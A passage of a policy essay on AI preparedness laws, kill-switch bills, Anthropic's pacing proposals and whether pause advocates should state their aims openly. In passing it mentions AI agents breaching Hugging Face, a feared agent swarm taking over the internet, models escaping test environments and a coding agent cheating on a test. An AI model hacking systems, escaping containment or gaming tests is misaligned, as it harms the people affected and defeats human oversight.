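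This group doesn't think preparation has to come first. In an earlier post, which a reader quoted in the comments, the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could require companies to pace AI development today, although preparation would make the pacing cheaper and more effective. Another reader replied that no statute mentions training runs or limits on computing power, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, not limit it. He guessed that a new law would take four to six years to lead to an enforceable rule. His argument about existing law is stronger, though the June restrictions on Anthropic show that an administration can act first and argue about its authority later. In any case, people who ask for a pause this year have no need to disguise it as preparedness.

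### Keeping the option open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for preparing without deciding. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows the best response. They also assume that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance, and that competent oversight takes years to build. They conclude that governments should regulate little for now but quickly acquire expertise, information and flexible legal powers.

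Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical only in the scale of the effort. They would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparation, and they argue that even a 5% chance of helping with such an important invention would justify this. But they want the burden on AI companies to be negligible. That would rule out a chip that needs a fresh licence to keep running, if the licence could hold up ordinary work, but it would allow most registries.

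They are undecided about what regulation AI will eventually need, but they oppose a halt today, calling both an international treaty against frontier AI and a moratorium on building data centres bad policies. Their starting point is that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and they doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer, since research would continue in authoritarian states. They accept that a stronger response might become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

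Dean Ball is a better example of someone who is undecided about slowing AI itself, as his comment on "Pacing the Frontier" made clear.

Winter and Bullock openly seek allies who disagree with them. They ask readers who favour a treaty or a moratorium to support preparation and to keep campaigning for more. MIRI, just as openly, seeks support for preparation from people who don't think a halt is necessary. Each side expects the same tools to serve its own ends, so at least one is probably wrong about where the tools will lead.

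Winter and Bullock feel safe making the offer because they see no realistic chance that a treaty or a data centre moratorium will become law in the near future. Their sincerity answers the hidden-aim claim, but their only answer to the slope claim is this political forecast. The forecast may well be right, but it covers the near term, when a moratorium is least likely anyway. We can infer little from it about what happens five years after governments acquire the flexible powers they recommend.

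### Amodei's slowdown without a pause

Dario Amodei wants AI companies to slow down and has twice denied wanting them to stop. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take long enough to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

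In September he explained why he had become more cautious. Since roughly the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors. He was also worried by the breach at Hugging Face, because he thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposals to slow or pause AI made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to doing human psychology with bacteria. He favours pacing now because current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, answered the September essay with "Dario is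 right", according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). Sam Altman agreed too.

Amodei now asks for a great deal. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then governments, including China's, to do the same. In November he outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Companies would also face mandatory testing by government agencies, licensed outside organisations, or both. A new model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this period substantially.

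Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. H.R. 9917, the kill switch bill, doesn't go nearly that far, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. So Amodei, who explicitly rejects a pause, is asking for more power over training than the bill would grant, and a government that used this power against every frontier training run would have imposed a pause. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given how poorly anyone can assess these risks. If Lifland is right, how far the power fell short of a pause would depend largely on officials' judgement.

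Lifland's main complaint is that the rest of the plan does too little. His group's forecasting model estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement in an AI model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. It is trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay those two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. It is also postponing the main training run of an AI model by six weeks, which the forecasting model estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

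These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is a little low, but no plausible correction would turn a few days into a moratorium. The equivalence claim is badly wrong about what Anthropic is doing now.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but on Lifland's figures the waiting period would add only about two months before AI research becomes fully automatic. He can close the gap with a much longer waiting period, the stricter parts of his plan or an agreement with China, but each would bring him closer to the people who want a pause. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to do it without an international deal. Amodei's position may prove unstable, and a critic could use that to argue that pacing will turn into pausing, but it isn't evidence that he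 secretly wants a pause today.

His own company has been less clear. In its essay of June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same. In November Amodei wrote that he "continues" to think a pause undesirable, implying that the position had not changed. A verified worldwide pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states reaching powerful AI first, but not his other two reasons for opposing a pause. Together, the two essays show that Anthropic has not settled whether it would welcome such a pause.

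Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects the opposite motive. He argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing at the frontier to set a good example. That may be unfair to Amodei, who has held some version of this view for years. But if business interests distort what he says about a pause, they would more likely make him oppose it than secretly favour it.

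### Moran and Americans for Responsible Innovation

Representative Moran wants the kill switch, and when he introduced the bill with Lieu he said, "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology ..." He also said that AI should keep advancing. Unless he was lying, he doesn't want a general halt, and nobody has produced evidence that he was.

ARI's view of a pause is harder to determine. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie presented the bill as a "commonsense safeguard" to keep humans in control and took no position on a pause. That is normal when endorsing a bill that has nothing to do with pausing. It would be a mistake to conclude from the endorsement that ARI rejects a pause, and a worse one to assume that ARI is hiding its view.

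The endorsement by ARI's president, Brad Carson, exists in two versions. In ARI's announcement, he says the government could act when a system "poses serious risks". In the version from Lieu's office, the system has to pose "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Someone evidently preferred the narrower phrase, but neither matches the bill, which requires an incident, sometimes a fairly trivial one. This is a small example of supporters making a power sound more limited than it is, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone wants a pause.

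### Where private and public statements differ

The best test of whether advocates are hiding their aims is a document they didn't expect the public to read. A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026, when Politico published it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

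About six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for more. He wanted the government to be able to block models through an administrative process, and he wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the company may bargain for a lighter law than its chief executive recommends in his essays. Either way, a company that secretly wanted a pause would have put the tougher terms in the private draft.

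Other evidence of concealment comes from people who want a halt. MIRI complains that people at other safety organisations water down their message in public. Miotti and colleagues say that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction and talk about it at house parties in the San Francisco Bay Area but not in public. They cite an Anthropic executive who said that the company keeps adjusting its communications to sound "softer". They also describe a common belief that ordinary people could never understand extinction risk, so campaigners need "sophisticated persuasion schemes". ControlAI rejects that belief, but its account implies that some people who share its fears accept it.

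Their most specific example is Sam Altman. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator later asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman didn't correct him and talked about employment. He seems to have let a milder version of his view stand. But he was leaving out a fear of extinction. He wasn't hiding a wish for regulation, since he recommended government licensing for AI at the same hearing.

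Critics who treat fear of AI as a wish to pause it overstate this evidence. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that could seize the internet, yet he rejects a pause. To show a hidden aim, critics need to find someone who wants a halt, supports a registry or a kill switch, and denies that the two are connected. None of the groups that endorsed Lieu's bill clearly fits that description. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want a ban and say so publicly, and Beall of the AI Policy Network said he wanted American AI to accelerate.

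The claim could fit some of the people MIRI and ControlAI accuse of timidity without naming, including employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously or without a comment. Some of them probably do want a halt and find it easier to ask for the option of one. To show that, a critic would have to find out who they are and what they have said in private.

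## Does openness about final aims help or hurt the advocates?

Campaigners who want to stop frontier AI disagree about whether to say so when they ask for something smaller, such as a registry or a kill switch. Some think officials trust people who admit what they want, while others think the admission drives away people who would have agreed to the smaller request. The evidence is thin, and interested parties collected much of it. It suggests that advocates lose little by saying how dangerous they think AI is, but probably lose some signatures by saying they want a ban.

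### The case for saying it

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, criticized people in AI safety for hiding their views. Leahy and Alfour had met many who thought all progress towards general AI should stop, but who judged this infeasible and publicly backed something milder. At the time this was usually a "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true.

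Their practical argument was that each person's caution makes it harder for everyone else to be frank. They had often heard that they were a minority even within AI safety, and they blamed this on people who privately agreed with them but endorsed scaling policies much more loudly. If fifty people favour a halt and each expects to be alone in saying so, nobody speaks, which confirms what each of them expected. Each person can therefore have good reason to hedge even though the hedging harms the whole group.

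Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that hedging looks suspicious. He recalls advising friends who were drafting SB 1047 to say openly that AI might cause extinction and to ask for stronger rules. He thinks politicians couldn't see why anyone who believed that everyone might die would ask for annual reports, so they took the bill for an attempt to protect big companies. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. One of the friends drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that Governor Newsom's veto fits both explanations. Newsom's stated reason, that the bill covered only the largest models, doesn't clearly support either.

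The history of SB 1047 does support the related argument that critics tend to find out what advocates want. Dean Ball embarrassed the bill's co-sponsor by pointing to the organisation's earlier, much stricter proposal. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, similarly warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that advocates who change their message to please one party will lose that party's trust, because the inconsistency will show.

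Whether openness helps the advocates depends on how likely their aims are to be discovered anyway. Suppose that 60% of legislators would support a registry if its advocates didn't mention wanting a moratorium, 50% would if they did, and 35% would if an opponent exposed the omission. With these invented numbers, keeping quiet wins more support on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. That chance is close to 100% for MIRI or ControlAI, which publish their aims on their own websites, but it may be close to zero for a congressional aide with a private opinion.

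MIRI's 2024 communications strategy gave three reasons for bluntness: other organisations were not being as candid, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and only the full message will persuade governments to do something as drastic as shutting down frontier AI worldwide. MIRI considers the third reason probably the most important, but it applies mainly to groups that also want a shutdown. A legislator can vote for a registry for many reasons, but hardly anyone would vote for a worldwide halt without believing that the alternative is catastrophe. MIRI expected its bluntness to lead some people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term. It asked for the off switch in the same document, as a "less dramatic request", so anyone who read the request could also see MIRI's final aim.

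### The case for asking for less

A reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay answered with a comparison to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this isn't dishonest unless they hide that they would prefer $20. The reader was right, and the comparison shows that candour and compromise conflict much less than supposed. The remaining question is whether admitting a preference for $20 makes it harder to win $15.

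Some people in Washington think openness hurts. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* interviewed policy workers while assessing a grant and found that they worried about "poisoning the well". They feared that newcomers would get meetings with congressional staff, propose something like a licensing regime and make beginners' mistakes. When an established group brought a similar proposal six months later, the staff would already associate it with fools. OliviaJ describes in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* having once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but becoming more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. Advocates who met congressional staff regularly have also reported that mentioning a ban or pause on superintelligence research brought blank stares and quickly ended the meeting.

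These are the impressions of experienced people, who also have a reason to think their own caution was wise. The commenter had heard only one second-hand story of somebody in Washington losing standing by speaking openly about superintelligence, and thought many of these advisers talked about AI-designed bioweapons when they were more worried about AI taking over, because that concern was easier to defend. The advisers did fear bioweapons, so this wasn't a lie, but it gave officials the wrong idea of what they feared most.

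Leahy and Alfour may have overestimated how many people were hiding something. One researcher replied that he had never hidden his view that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, though he thought doing so would be costly and politically difficult. Another thought that scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them well. A third said he would press a magic button to stop progress towards general AI for 50 years, but did not think it very important for everyone to say such things. Leahy and Alfour treated people with quite different opinions as if they shared one secret belief. Jordan Schachtel made the same mistake from the other side when he treated the kill switch bill's endorsers as a single network.

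Another commenter distinguished being open about the danger from being open about the remedy. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying publicly that climate change was a real risk, but that pressing them to endorse lower consumption had damaged it. This is only his opinion about climate politics, but the distinction is useful because advocates can tell an official that AI might kill everyone without asking for a ban.

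Another commenter suggested a compromise for organisations in this position, which is to state both what they would ideally like and what they are asking for now. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) suggests something similar for researchers at AI companies. They could say that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous systems until someone knows how to do it safely, and that they would cooperate if enough others did. Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026.

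### Soares and Mowshowitz on the July letter

Soares went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024". The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would admire a joint statement that opened with how much the bridge could improve commutes.

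Mowshowitz agreed that this sentence was too soft, but he defended most of the others. Soares objected most seriously to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean the current problem of models escaping from test environments, while signatories would mean self-improving machines that might replace humanity. "Yes, this is maximally ambiguous on purpose," Mowshowitz replied, and he thought that was the right choice. The letter let people who worry only about hacking and people who expect extinction call together for governments to prepare.

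They also disagreed about "security measures" and "oversight". Soares thought these would be useless against a superintelligence and that mentioning them would make the problem sound manageable. Mowshowitz thought they were necessary even if they weren't sufficient. He wrote that it was easier to get people to agree to necessary steps first and deal with sufficiency afterwards. A critic who believes the slope claim could quote this against him, since it describes getting people to agree to a first step before they know that its advocates think it inadequate. This is an ordinary way to persuade people, and Mowshowitz described it in public, but it is also what critics mean by the thin end of the wedge.

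Whether the letter's vagueness supports the claim of a hidden aim depends on what the vague words conceal. The signatories' published comments showed that they disagreed about slowing AI, so they had no shared position for the word "pace" to hide. "Emerging risks" is harder to defend. If Soares is right, many signatories had in mind something definite and much more alarming than an ordinary reader would guess. Even then, the phrase would be concealing what they feared rather than a plan to pause.

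Plainer words might not have protected the letter either. Soares would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". A headline writer who cut "option" from the July letter would have cut it from Soares's version too, and presented the letter as a call to stop.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought it would have put off many signatories. Nobody knows how many, but between 6 and 10 of the 70 people who commented on the first day wanted a slowdown now or soon. If all 1,224 people who had signed when Mowshowitz wrote were like the commenters, between 105 and 175 of them would have signed a letter demanding a slowdown. That is probably too low, because some people who signed without commenting would have agreed. Soares was asking only for the option to stop, which would have lost fewer signatories. But the breadth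 of support was a large part of the news. Fortune quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who found it striking that so many staff from rival companies agreed.

Mowshowitz defends vagueness in a letter but not in testimony. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he criticised Anthropic's Jack Clark for repeatedly pulling back from telling Congress important things and emphasising lesser worries. The two positions are consistent because a letter needs wording that more than a thousand people can sign, while a witness speaks for himself or his company. A legislator who asks a witness a direct question relies on his answer to learn what he thinks.

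### Officials who are willing to listen

ControlAI has the most detailed record of frank lobbying. García Martínez held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 of them with a parliamentarian in person. About 42% of the first briefings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with the House of Lords and 22% with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

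When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February. This is the best evidence for frankness, because the people it proved wrong knew Parliament well. But it is evidence only for frankness about the danger, since the statement doesn't ask for a ban. García Martínez explains that ControlAI made the case for prohibition later, as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. So an organisation that campaigns for candour also began with the easier request, though it never denied wanting a ban.

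*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 from more than 160 meetings, and a conversion rate of about 48.5% among politicians who had not already been supporters. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of signatories apparently signed without a meeting or before it began. The conversion rate also has no comparison group. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more worried about it than those who decline, and the paper doesn't give the number who declined.

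A comparison with eight other British campaigns placed ControlAI's at or near the top for speed, given its small staff. But 32 of its 125 signatories sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were almost evenly divided between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12. That campaign had a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already knew, so ControlAI's result is still impressive, but the comparison doesn't show that frankness produced it. García Martínez credits other causes too, including public alarm about deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

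Support for an explicit ban can be roughly compared with support for the milder request. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence in the United Kingdom. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement, which suggests that asking for a ban loses about a quarter of the signatures. The true loss could be larger, because ControlAI had probably gained supporters over the summer, and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave people a new reason to worry.

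Canada points the same way. ControlAI's statement there openly calls for an international prohibition. It lists 13 names from several parties, one of them signing for all the Bloc Québécois MPs, which brings the total to about 33 politicians. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, so a little over a quarter signed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian campaign was newer and the Bloc's MPs signed together. Still, a quarter is far more than one would expect if calling for a prohibition made politicians unwilling to engage.

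The people who signed in Britain mostly had no power to act. lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Neither moderation nor frankness has moved the government, which did not adopt Alex Sobel's clause on emergency shutdowns in the spring and rejected the ban he proposed in September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that ControlAI drew up the ban bill and that bills from backbenchers very rarely become law. Sobel moved from a shutdown power to a ban within a few months, which is what critics of preparedness predict. But the first step had failed, so it can't have made the second easier, and ControlAI had openly helped to draft both.

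American politicians are less willing to go on record. Soares reports that after other dinner guests had cautiously mentioned Iranian nuclear material, an elected official described fearing that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process might start within three years. Yet none of the members of Congress who privately praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, would endorse it publicly. Of seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is small, and Soares acknowledges that most of the famous people he emailed without an introduction didn't reply and that most people working in AI declined to comment.

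Ted Lieu is a counterexample to the idea that frankness ruins a politician. By lgonza's account, he was the only sitting legislator who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI when ControlAI began its campaign. He has since found Republican cosponsors for his kill switch bill, and House Democrats have promoted him. The statement was about a danger, though, and he has never asked for a pause.

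### The public in experiments

Activists sometimes argue that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights groups and the other about the climate movement. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, people saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more, but giving the other group a radical agenda didn't have this effect.

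That result doesn't help the candid side much. MIRI and ControlAI have radical agendas but use conventional tactics, such as books and briefings. If the experiments carry over to AI, MIRI's open call for a worldwide halt won't win support for a registry. The experiments also give little reason to fear that it will ruin the registry's chances. Radical tactics can also backfire, since Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that carried them out.

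A field study from Britain found a similar flank effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other causes are hard to rule out. It also concerned tactics again, rather than openness about final aims.

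Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier reported in 2003 that people judged a company most harshly when it obviously stood to gain from a socially useful campaign but claimed purely public-spirited motives. Admitting the benefit reduced the reaction, which suggests that people objected less to the motive than to the apparent deception. On this evidence, an advocate who says "I want a halt, and this bill isn't one" should do better than one who denies wanting a halt and then has to explain an old blog post calling for one. However, people expect companies to want profits, while wanting to stop frontier AI is more divisive. Some people will reject a bill once they learn that its advocates want a halt, even if the advocates say so openly.

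One finding suggests that stating the larger demand first could even help. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for an afternoon, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, and half then agreed to the zoo trip. A German team repeated the experiment in 2021 and found the effect again. Cialdini attributed it to reciprocity, in which one person's concession makes the other feel obliged to concede something too. A campaigner who asks for a ban and settles for a kill switch seems to be doing the same thing. But MIRI hasn't given anything up, because it still wants the halt, and legislators are used to people who start by asking for more than they expect to get.

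There are fewer experiments about AI itself. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in 2025, whether headlines about existential risk distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is some reassurance for people who talk frankly about extinction, but the experiments didn't test frankness about a remedy such as a pause. Polling shows that this kind of remedy isn't especially unpopular. Half of American adults wanted a pause in the Politico poll, and 64% of the 2,000 adults in a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built.

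Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle whether openness helps or hurts the advocates. It would describe the same kill switch bill to three groups, changing only one sentence about its supporters. One group would read that they oppose any pause, another that they hope for an eventual ban, and the third that they hid this hope until a journalist revealed it. Detecting a five-point drop from 50% support would take about 1,560 people in each group, and a survey of that size is cheap compared with most lobbying campaigns.

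### Opponents who have made up their minds

Openness doesn't win over committed opponents, but it changes what they argue about. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar put their proposed ban in the title of their bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and would require federal approval before companies could deploy other advanced systems. Nobody could accuse the sponsors of hiding a ban, and the libertarian magazine Reason instead attacked the bill's definition of the AI it would ban. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid.

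That is a better argument than most of those about motives, since anyone can check it against the text. It also shows a disadvantage of openness, because a ban has to define what it bans and opponents can test that definition on today's products. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, described its support as coming from the Democratic Party's progressive wing, whereas Lieu's narrower bill had a Republican sponsor from the start. Sanders's name may explain much of this difference, since few Republicans would support a bill of his on any subject.

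An explicit ban still drew some support from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was speaking for himself. Only a few employees endorsed it by name, while more than 1,100 signed the July letter, but it is much riskier for employees to endorse a bill that could send their managers to prison.

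Some opponents will suspect a hidden motive whatever advocates say. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) said he signed the July letter because he agreed with it, and complained that certain people find ulterior motives in any call for AI regulation. He believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He guesses that critics are suspicious partly out of fear, because they would find it disturbing if the signatories were sincere. That guess is also a claim about hidden motives, and he offers no more evidence for it than his critics do for theirs.

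Advocates gain almost nothing by concealing their aims from opponents who already suspect a pause. Leaving the pause out of a press release won't reassure these opponents, and they will use any evidence that it was left out deliberately. Critics of ControlAI can call its position extreme, but they can't claim to have uncovered it, because its founder published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) in Time on the day that Sanders introduced his bill.

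### Promises that limit a slope

Advocates who admit that their final aim is a moratorium can't be accused of hiding it. But the admission makes the slippery-slope objection more pressing, because legislators now know that the people behind a registry will later ask for a moratorium. Personal assurances don't help much, since they don't bind later campaigners. Limits written into the law help more, and several have been in use for decades.

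Sunset clauses make a power expire on a set date. Congress banned assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. The surveillance power in section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in March 2020. Emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 also expire after a year, but the president can renew them alone. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. A sunset clause therefore protects against a permanent halt only if somebody other than the official using the power has to vote to extend it.

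A registry needs a different safeguard, a limit on what officials may do with the records. American gun dealers must keep sales records, but the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids federal regulations that would turn those records into a national registry. The ban has lasted four decades, although Congress could repeal it. It also makes the records less useful, because officials tracing a gun used in a crime must work through dealers' paperwork. An AI law could similarly require companies to report training runs but bar the agency from requiring its approval for them. Critics who think that reporting will turn into licensing would then have a specific clause to defend.

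The triggers are the weakest part of the AI Kill Switch Act, because the broadest one might cover a coding agent that cheats on a test. Lieu could adopt the catastrophic-risk condition from Sobel's clause without losing anything he says he wants.

Court review can come before an order, as in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, or after it, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. Federal courts already use a compromise in other emergencies. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. Under a similar rule, the Secretary could shut a model down at once and would have two weeks to convince a court that it should stay off.

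The conditions for restarting are the hardest to write. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the agency had set new pilot training requirements. That worked because investigators had found the fault. A halt that followed a particular jailbreak could have similar conditions, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June would have been much easier to defend if it had listed some.

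A general halt has no such list. Signatories of the July letter like viemccoy, who dreads a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates", will want to know what would end it. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, have no numerical threshold, and no official has the job of deciding when they have been met.
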